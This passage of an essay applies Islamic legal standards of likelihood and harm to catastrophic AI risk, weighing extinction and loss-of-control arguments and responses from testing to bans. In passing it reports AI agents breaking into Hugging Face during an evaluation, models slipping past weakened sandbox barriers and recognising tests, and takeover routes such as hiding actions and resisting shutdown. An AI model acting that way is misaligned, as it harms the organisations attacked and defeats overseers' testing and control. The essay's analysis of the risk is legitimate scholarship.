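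One route to such abilities is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then design still better ones. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes this from the help AI already gives researchers. That help doesn't show that each improvement will reliably lead to the next with little human direction. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) thinks the process is plausible because of current AI's abilities in programming, mathematics and research, and notes that companies are starting to pursue it. He also argues that people don't even have a clear framework for thinking about where it would lead.

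There are no comparable incidents for extinction. The case that AI could cause it consists of arguments about what could happen if very capable systems escaped control, or if people used them to make weapons. A system might attack people directly or leave them unable to keep their surroundings habitable. These arguments could be correct, but the break-in and the sandbox tests support only their early steps.

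### The case that the probabilities have no basis

Shendruk rejects all such numbers. A forecast of rain draws on physics and long weather records, and the odds of dying in a plane crash come from a century of flights. Forecasters of extinction by AI have no such data. She calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and argues that averaging many hunches only produces another hunch. She quotes the academics Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write that forecasters of AI catastrophe have no special knowledge, evidence or models that would make their guesses more credible than anyone else's.

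She is right that the numbers are imprecise. Nobody can show that the risk is 10% and not 5% or 20%, and estimates as far apart as Yampolskiy's and LeCun's can't both be close to the truth. But evidence can still show that an event is more or less likely before it has ever happened. Before anyone had landed on the Moon, engineers could test an engine and conclude that one design was more dangerous than another. The July break-in is partial evidence of this kind. If no probability of catastrophe has any basis, then neither does one close to zero. LeCun's comparison with nuclear war is also a hunch, although it doesn't give a percentage.

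Axios replies to Narayanan and Kapoor that employees of AI companies see models the public has not seen. That could give them special knowledge, but outsiders can't check it until someone publishes it.

Shendruk also thinks that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, and points to a database of more than 1,600 incidents, including a fraud that used deepfakes to cheat an 86-year-old woman out of nearly $1 million. These incidents may be a good reason to spend more time preventing fraud, but they don't make a catastrophe less likely.

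In *AI going rogue?*, a more systematic criticism, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. Authors often moved from existing AI to a vaguely defined general intelligence, and some assumed that machines would become conscious. Many calculated probabilities and dates, which the reviewers thought gave speculation an "aura" of objectivity. Almost none discussed the chips, investment and politics on which AI depends. The reviewers conclude that the futures described in these papers are too speculative for policymakers to prioritize.

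One of the few exceptions they praise is a paper by Thorstad, who doubts that machine intelligence can keep growing faster and faster. He expects it to meet physical limits and diminishing returns from research, and says extraordinary claims should require extraordinary evidence.

The review is better evidence about the quality of this literature than about AI itself. Bareis and colleagues searched for papers in September 2024, so their sample could not include anything on the incidents of 2026. They used two academic databases and acknowledge that these do not cover all publications or scientific views. A claim can also be true when its supporters argue for it badly. For example, the agents did not need to be conscious to attack Hugging Face. Thorstad's doubts about growth look weaker now that AI has progressed faster than most forecasters expected, though this doesn't prove that progress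 will continue until machines far surpass people.

The reviewers' complaint about material conditions is harder to answer. An AI system that killed everyone would also kill the people who run its power stations and make its chips. Anyone who forecasts extinction therefore has to explain how the system would keep running without them, or why it would kill them anyway. The objection applies less to loss of control, because people could still be alive and working.

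Security experts, however, argue that the same incidents call for tighter oversight and not for panic, according to Hall in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*. This seems reasonable for agents whose abilities are close to those of the people guarding them, since companies have long experience of defending computers against human attackers. Hinton worries about systems far beyond that level. Field reports that he compares a person supervising one to a five-year-old supervising a very tough adult. If such systems are possible, experience with ordinary hackers will be a poor guide to them, even if it remains a good guide to today's agents.

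## Which catastrophic AI scenarios meet which standard

A jurist who accepted all this evidence would still have to decide whether it is strong enough to change a ruling. Muslim scholars have begun to rule on AI, but mostly on questions other than catastrophe.

### How Muslim scholars have judged harm from AI

The most prominent ruling is the International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Resolution No. 258 (3/26) Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The academy belongs to the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, an association of Muslim-majority states. The resolution permits people to develop and use AI by default, on six conditions. Most of these concern lawful purposes, honesty, privacy and respect for religion. Two concern danger, requiring that AI bring benefit and prevent harm, and that it not involve threats to individual, societal or national security.

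The resolution does not mention catastrophe or specify how likely a threat must be. The academy presumably meant its security condition to exclude only systems whose threats have some evidence behind them, since it had just declared AI permissible by default. Taken literally, the condition would exclude any system that poses any threat at all, and a critic could imagine a threat from almost any software. A jurist would have to find the standard of likelihood elsewhere. According to The Peninsula (2025), a Qatari newspaper, scholars at the same meeting held a separate session on the presumption that things continue as they were. The resolution doesn't apply that presumption to AI, although the presumption bears directly on who has to prove what about a new system.

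*Kerangka Fiqh bagi Kecerdasan Buatan dalam Islam* ("A Jurisprudential Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Islam"; Ashaari, Subri and colleagues, 2026) reviews the 33 papers on AI that scholars from 20 countries presented at that meeting. It sorts them by five topics: whether AI can have legal capacity, who is responsible for what it does, who pays for the damage, whether humanlike machines wrongly imitate God's creation, and whether AI alters that creation. The topics do not include how likely a harm must be.

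Seven of the papers deal with compensation. Under the rules in several of them, the manufacturer pays when the system is faulty and the user pays when the user was careless. Rules like these apply after the damage is done. They suit a case where an AI agent breaks into a company's computers, because the company survives to make a claim. Nobody could make a claim after extinction, and there might be no court able to enforce an award after a permanent loss of control.

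Ashaari and colleagues complain that most of the papers don't distinguish systems built for particular tasks from artificial general intelligence, which could learn and make decisions about as broadly as a person. But they describe the debate about general intelligence as philosophy and supposition about the future, not a present legal reality. Their examples of task-specific systems are face recognition, spam filters and basic chatbots, a category that fits the AI agents of late 2026 poorly.

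Some of the papers forbid things with little attention to likelihood. Two use the principle of blocking the means to reject robots that look almost exactly like people, because such robots might confuse people's beliefs about what separates a human being from a machine. A scholar who reasons this way could hardly object in principle to blocking a machine for fear of a disaster. His ruling on robots has extra support, though, from several hadith that forbid making images of living things.

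AbuTaleb, Alkiek and colleagues (2026) come closer to a standard in *Toward an Islamic Ethics and Fiqh of Artificial Intelligence*, published by the Yaqeen Institute, a Muslim research institute in the United States. They explain how to weigh the benefits of an AI application against its harms, and they give definite harms priority over speculative benefits. They give no rule for the reverse case, a speculative harm set against definite benefits, which is how a sceptic would describe extinction by AI. Elsewhere they allow jurists to restrict an application that could lead to greater harm, even if the harm is not immediate or certain. They conclude that restraint is a necessity where harm is "credible and far-reaching".

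AbuTaleb and colleagues use the example of a chatbot that issues fatwas, the answers that jurists give to questions about Islamic law. They would forbid it to do so on its own, partly because people might stop consulting living scholars. They attach no probability to this prediction, and the harm is much less grave than extinction, at least in worldly terms. If a credible prediction of that harm can justify a prohibition, a credible prediction of catastrophe presumably can too. But they don't assess extinction or a permanent loss of control, and they had a milder remedy available, since AI can assist human scholars without replacing them.

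Other scholars have concentrated on harms that already happen. Fazal, in *AI and Islamic Jurisprudence*, describes a conference that Egypt's fatwa authority held in August 2025, mainly about whether a machine can do a jurist's work. He also discusses a paper by Shawki Allam, a former Grand Mufti of Egypt, who applies the doctrine of blocking the means to digital harm and crime. Fatima al-Uhaydib (2026), a legal theorist at Majmaah University in Saudi Arabia, connects the same doctrine with digital fatwas, diagnostic robots and deepfakes. Abdelnour (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Islamic Theology of Technology*, uses it against privacy violations, biased algorithms and manipulation. Kannike and Fahm (2025) emphasise similar dangers in *Exploring the Ethical Governance of Artificial Intelligence from an Islamic Ethical Perspective*. A jurist has little reason to grade the likelihood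 of such harms, because nobody disputes that they occur.

A few Muslim writers mention larger dangers. Noordin and Zailan (2025) find that warnings from Stephen Hawking, Geoffrey Hinton and Elon Musk resonate with Islamic teaching on accountability, but this finding is not a judgment of how likely the warnings are to come true. Abdelnour reports that Shoaib Malik, a contemporary scholar of Islam and science, treats the risks of AI as intellectual provocations rather than existential dangers. Çelik (2023), in *Answering Divine Love*, expects that a superintelligence may exceed people in intelligence and power, but he asks the theological question of what would then still be distinctive about human beings.

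Chaudhary (2024), in *The Future and the Artificial*, is more hostile to AI. He compares its engineers to Pharaoh's sorcerers, who in the Quran make ropes and staffs look alive. He thinks AI companies exaggerate what they have made, and he worries about the power this gives them. He wants individuals and communities to be able to refuse AI without suffering for it. He doesn't grade likelihood or assess catastrophe. But a permanent loss of control over AI would take away the choice to refuse it, so a reader could share his doubts about machine minds and still fear that outcome.

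Assahifa's *Is Artificial Intelligence Haram?*, an essay by a Moroccan-American professor emeritus who is not writing as a jurist, is mainly about extinction. It presents AI as a project to replace humanity and quotes Musk's remark that people might be a "biological bootloader" for digital superintelligence. The essay doesn't estimate how likely extinction is. If the people building AI did intend to replace humanity, it might not need to, because al-Shatibi considers likelihood only when nobody intends the harm. But a few provocative remarks don't establish what thousands of engineers want, and some of the people who predict extinction are trying to prevent it, so without proof of intention the argument still depends on likelihood.

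### Three claims and five standards

The classification below is reasoned from the jurists' rules, but it is not a ruling, which only a qualified jurist could give. The act being assessed is building and running AI systems more capable than today's.

| Standard | More damage by agents, such as break-ins | Permanent loss of control | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plain scale | Preponderant belief at least | Remote possibility at 10%, almost doubt at nearly 50% | Remote possibility at 10% |
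| Al-Shatibi's classes | Rare or frequent, depending on what one counts | No record of frequency | No record of frequency |
| The rule against presumed harm | Satisfied | Some evidence, but too unlikely for al-Soswa | Mainly testimony and argument, and too unlikely for al-Soswa |
| A lower threshold for graver harm | Satisfied only if the damage outweighs the benefit | Satisfied at 10% if the evidence is sound | Satisfied at 10% if the evidence is sound |
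| The duty to avert possible harm | Investigate and take precautions | Investigate; anything further is disputed | Investigate; anything further is disputed |

The claim with the best evidence may justify the mildest response. AI agents have already broken into other organisations' computers, and companies are running more agents, so more break-ins are very likely. But al-Shatibi's rule on outcomes prohibits an act only if the harm also equals or exceeds the benefit. If agents do far more good than damage, a jurist could be certain of further break-ins and still permit companies to run agents, provided the companies improved the barriers.

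For loss of control, the grade depends on the period. Paul Christiano's estimate for one year was closer to 10% than 1%, while his estimate for three years, if companies take no proactive steps, was nearly 50%. Even a constant risk would change grade over time. If the chance were 10% every year, the cumulative chance would pass 50% in the seventh year, so a remote possibility would become more likely than not without any new evidence. The classical definitions don't specify a period. Al-Shatibi's example of the well suggests counting the risk for as long as the danger lasts, since the digger is responsible for people who fall in next year as well as tomorrow.

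If someone thinks all such estimates are guesswork and nothing favours either answer, he is by definition in doubt. The plain scale ranks doubt above remote possibility, so he oddly gives the danger a higher grade than someone who has studied the evidence and settled on 10%. This doesn't help the critic of AI much, because doubt is usually too weak to change a ruling.

Loss of control might not kill anyone, and human control of the earth is not among the five things that al-Ghazali thought the law protects. A jurist could derive the value of that control from the Quran's description of people as God's stewards on earth (2:30), which Abdelnour makes central to his account of AI. Stewards who can no longer decide anything can't look after what God entrusted to them. Çelik, however, expects stewardship to stop distinguishing people from other creatures once a superintelligence exists, and he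 looks for their distinctiveness in how they respond to God's love. A jurist who agreed with him might consider loss of control less grave, at least if people remained free to worship.

Al-Soswa's requirement that a harm be definite affects claims about extinction and loss of control differently. Extinction is definite in size, though the people who warn of it describe many possible routes to it. Loss of control could mean anything from relying too much on software to complete subjection. Christiano's definition of a takeover is more precise.

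A break-in is at least a small failure of control, but no smaller version of extinction has occurred, so a jurist looking for an indicator of it would have to rely mostly on expert testimony. Jurists accept testimony about matters outside common experience, so the claim isn't mere imagination. But a jurist who accepted a 10% chance of losing control would still need a reason to think the systems would then kill everyone. If the chance of that were 20%, the probability of extinction by this route would be 2%.

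### A 10% chance of extinction

Suppose a jurist nevertheless accepts that a planned AI system has a 10% chance of killing everyone. On the percentage gloss this is a remote possibility, so he will permit the system if he disregards remote possibilities. If he goes by expected loss instead, he will forbid it whenever the loss would be more than nine times the benefit. If the loss would be 99 times the benefit, he would forbid the system at any probability above 1%.

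A better estimate would probably not resolve the disagreement between the two jurists. At 5% or 20%, the danger would still be a remote possibility under the gloss and well above a 1% threshold. The jurists could agree on every fact and still disagree, because they differ over whether the gravity of a harm changes the proof it needs.

Expected loss doesn't automatically favour prohibition either. With about 8 billion people alive, a 10% chance of extinction is an expected loss of 800 million lives. To offset this, the system would have to save about 890 million lives if it went well. Around 60 million people die each year, so an AI system that halved the number of deaths for thirty years would prevent 900 million. That is very optimistic, but a developer who believed it could accept the 10% estimate and the expected-loss formula and still want to go ahead.

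The calculation changes if developers could make the same system safer by building it a year later. Waiting would then mean losing one year of benefits, which on the same optimistic assumption is 30 million lives, or slightly less than 0.4% of everyone alive. The delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction from 10% to 9.6%. Nobody can measure so small a change, but evidently even a small reduction in the danger can justify a delay. There does have to be some reduction, and a delay that only let a less careful developer take the lead could increase the danger.

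### Which type of act is it?

Al-Shatibi's classes apply only to types of act whose results people have seen. A developer about to release a new system could describe the release in at least three ways.

The grade of likelihood depends on how the act is described. If the act is "releasing software", catastrophe is extremely rare, because companies have released enormous numbers of programs and none has ended civilisation. But that description includes programs nobody fears, such as calculators, and it leaves out what the developer knows about this particular program, just as "selling grapes" leaves out that the customer makes wine.

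If the act is deploying autonomous agents, the record is short but relevant. Agents have attacked outsiders, and the sandbox tests measured how often models got past weakened barriers. Harm may be rare for one agent doing one task but frequent for a company that runs thousands of agents. People have so far been able to stop the agents, so the record contains no permanent loss of control.

The last description is building something more capable than people. Programs are already better than people at chess and some kinds of mathematics, and this has not given them power over anybody. The relevant system would be better than people at the things that would keep it out of their control, such as hiding its actions and resisting shutdown. No such system has existed, so the frequency of disaster is undefined. Hinton's comparison to a five-year-old supervising a very tough adult is an argument about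 what would happen, so it can't establish a frequency.

AbuTaleb and colleagues describe a step in legal reasoning in which a jurist verifies whether a new thing has the features on which an old ruling depended. For AI, they suggest considering how autonomous and predictable a system is, whether it learns, and whether it could do things its programmer neither intended nor could foresee. By these tests, an AI agent is not much like ordinary software.

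They nevertheless conclude that AI systems are only tools. Two of the papers that Ashaari and colleagues review compare an AI system to a riding animal, whose rider pays for the damage it does. AbuTaleb and colleagues reject a similar comparison with a trained dog, because developers can constrain an AI system by design, for example by requiring human approval. The attack on Hugging Face, the month after their paper appeared, weakens the assumption that developers can constrain the agents whenever they choose to, though it doesn't make the agents legally responsible. A jurist who preferred the comparison with animals could ask how often AI systems of this kind escape their constraints.

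The second of the three descriptions is closest to al-Shatibi's practice, as long as the jurist adds that the new agents are more capable than any before them. It includes what the developer can see and what plausibly affects the result. It provides a frequency for ordinary damage, but only some smaller-scale failures for loss of control, so there the jurist has to return to the grades of belief and the quality of the witnesses.

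Even a long record without a catastrophe would be strong evidence only against the higher levels of risk. Suppose companies have released 100 advanced models without a catastrophe. If each release had carried an independent 3% chance of one, the chance of a clean record would have been about 5%, so a risk that high now looks unlikely. If each had carried a 1% chance, the chance of a clean record would have been about 37%, so the record does little to rule out that risk. The record is even weaker evidence about a model that can do things the first 100 could not.

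The developer and the jurist may also differ on whether to assess releases separately or together. A company that decides on one model at a time might accept a 1% risk of catastrophe for each. If it released twenty, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 18%. Malik's approach to credit sales would favour judging the whole practice, because judging each release separately never takes the total risk into account.

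### What each standard could justify

The proof a jurist needs depends on what he wants to do about the danger.

| Response | What people would lose | Proof required | Whether a 10% estimate is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety testing | Time and money | A possible harm with some evidence behind it | Yes |
| A pause on more capable systems | Their benefits for a time | Preponderant belief, unless gravity lowers the threshold | Only if gravity lowers it |
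| A permanent ban on such systems | Their benefits for good | The same, with a larger loss to outweigh | Only if gravity lowers it and the harm outweighs that loss |
| Killing innocent people | Their lives | Certainty or close to it for al-Ghazali | No |

Testing is the easiest response to justify. The duty to avert possible harm began as a duty to inquire. Jurists who reject such a general duty could still support testing because it burdens people so little, just as Ibn Abd al-Salam avoided sun-heated water when other water was available. AbuTaleb and colleagues would also hold developers liable for harm they could have foreseen, which would give developers a reason to look for it.

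Inquiry can itself cause harm. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during an evaluation. A jurist would therefore have to judge the test itself by its possible outcomes, and could require stronger barriers before permitting it. Some models recognise when they are being tested, so passing a test would not end the duty to inquire.

A pause stops people from doing something otherwise permitted, so it needs more support. The usual standard is preponderant belief, and a 10% chance of catastrophe falls far short of it. Malik accepted frequent harm as grounds for prohibition, but this doesn't clearly support a pause, because there is no record of frequent catastrophes. A jurist who wants a pause at 10% has to argue that the gravity of the harm lowers the threshold. He can add that a pause, like Umar's objection to marriages with non-Muslim women, need last only as long as the danger, and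 could end once developers showed that they could control a more capable system.

Al-Shatibi's rule about compensation would affect the design of a pause. A government can pay a company for a delay, but it can't compensate a patient who dies waiting for a cure that the delayed system would have found. A jurist could reduce this problem by limiting the pause to the systems that create the danger and exempting narrower medical tools.

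A permanent ban gives up every future benefit, including those of a system that developers might later have made safe. If a pause would remove most of the danger, the jurist has little reason to go further. To justify a permanent ban, he would need evidence that no amount of waiting would help. None of this supports a ban on AI as a whole, and the International Islamic Fiqh Academy's default permission for ordinary uses could coexist with a prohibition on training one kind of system.

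These estimates cannot justify violence against the people who build AI. Even an estimate of nearly 50% is far below the near-certainty that al-Ghazali required in the case of the captives, and it also falls short of al-Razi's standard of preponderant belief. Killing the staff of one laboratory would be murder, and the other laboratories would keep working.

In Ibn Abd al-Salam's example, passengers must throw the cargo overboard because their ship is already sinking. They would have no such excuse for throwing away a merchant's goods in calm weather because one voyage in ten ends badly. The example therefore doesn't justify destroying a company's computers to prevent an AI catastrophe that isn't already under way.

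Individuals may hold themselves to a stricter standard than they could impose on others. Ibn Abd al-Salam wrote that pious scruple rests mostly on remote possibility. A Muslim engineer could therefore refuse to train the next model even if the evidence of harm were too weak to justify a prohibition. This is close to the freedom to refuse that Chaudhary defends. Refusing does little to protect the engineer, however, because an extinction would also kill people who have nothing to do with AI.

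### The case for setting the danger aside

A jurist who thought the scenarios fell short could begin from the principle that new things are permitted. The critic of AI is asking him to forbid a useful activity because of an event that has never occurred, based on expert estimates that range from almost zero to near certainty. Even if the experts are sincere, most of their estimates are below 50%, so they don't meet al-Soswa's condition. If he made an exception for this fear, he would have to consider every other frightening prediction, and would end up forbidding what God permitted.

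Much of this is persuasive against a ban but weaker against testing, which doesn't permanently forbid anything permitted. Disagreement among experts also doesn't eliminate the danger. If one doctor puts a patient's chance of dying at 20% and another at 1%, the patient has no reason to treat it as zero. To dismiss the danger altogether, the jurist would need a reason to think the more worried witnesses have no evidence, and the incidents of 2026 make such a reason hard to find.

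He could also point to earlier mistakes and argue that today's fears might look just as foolish in fifty years. AbuTaleb and colleagues recount that some religious scholars in Arabia opposed the radio because they feared sorcery. King Abdulaziz had reciters in Mecca read the Quran over it, and scholars more than 500 miles away in Riyadh heard them clearly, which helped to persuade them.

But the scholars' fear was about what a radio was, and one broadcast could dispel it, whereas a polite conversation with an AI system can't dispel the fear that a later system will escape control. The story better supports asking developers for a demonstration that bears on the danger. If they could show that a system stays under control even when it has a chance to escape and doesn't suspect a test, a jurist would have good reason to lower his estimate of the danger's likelihood.

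Some Muslims may object that AI cannot cause human extinction, because Islamic tradition holds that certain events, including the return of Jesus, will come before the end of the world. This belief would rule out total extinction before those events, but not mass death or a loss of control. Jurists have also not let people use God's decree to excuse recklessness. The jurists who forbade a man to sail when he was as likely to drown as to arrive did so while believing that God had already fixed the hour of his death.

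### The case for acting on it

The opposing jurist can cite several kinds of evidence for the danger without claiming that catastrophe is likely: failures on a smaller scale, warnings from people who know the systems, and in a few cases warnings from people who gave up money to speak. The harm would be the gravest possible in this world, and nobody could correct the mistake afterwards. "Credible and far-reaching" seems to describe this harm fairly. If AbuTaleb and colleagues are right that such harm calls for restraint, the jurist can use their standard, although they applied it to chatbots that answer religious questions.

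He can also cite jurists who acted on less than preponderant belief. Malik forbade credit sales because people often abused them, al-Nawawi forbade a voyage when the odds of drowning were even, and Yazdi did not let a sick man fast if the man had good reason to fear that fasting would injure him.

An opponent would reply that none of these rulings stops other people from doing something lawful because of a 10% chance of an unprecedented harm, and this seems correct. Malik had seen the abuse he was trying to prevent, even odds are five times as high as 10%, and Yazdi's patient is protecting his own body by not fasting. A jurist who wants to forbid the next generation of AI over a 10% risk has to extend the rulings by analogy, and he should present the result as a new judgement, not as settled law.

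His best reason for extending them is that the earlier jurists never had to consider an act that might kill everyone. When a pilgrim drowns, his community survives, and later pilgrims can learn from the wreck. People exposed to AI also haven't agreed to the risk, as a passenger does by boarding a ship. They are more like villagers living below a dam that someone else is building. If an engineer warned of a 10% chance that the dam would fail, most people would think that was enough to stop work until somebody had examined the rock.

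It is hard to set a lower limit. If a 10% chance is enough to restrict a lawful act, a later jurist may ask about 1%, or one in a million, and about other technologies that frighten credible people. Requiring an indicator excludes pure invention, but not every small risk with some evidence behind it. A jurist could add that the precaution must actually reduce the danger and must not be more burdensome than the danger justifies. He would still have to choose a probability below which even the death of everyone is too unlikely to justify a restriction, and neither al-Shatibi nor Ibn Abd al-Salam gave a number.
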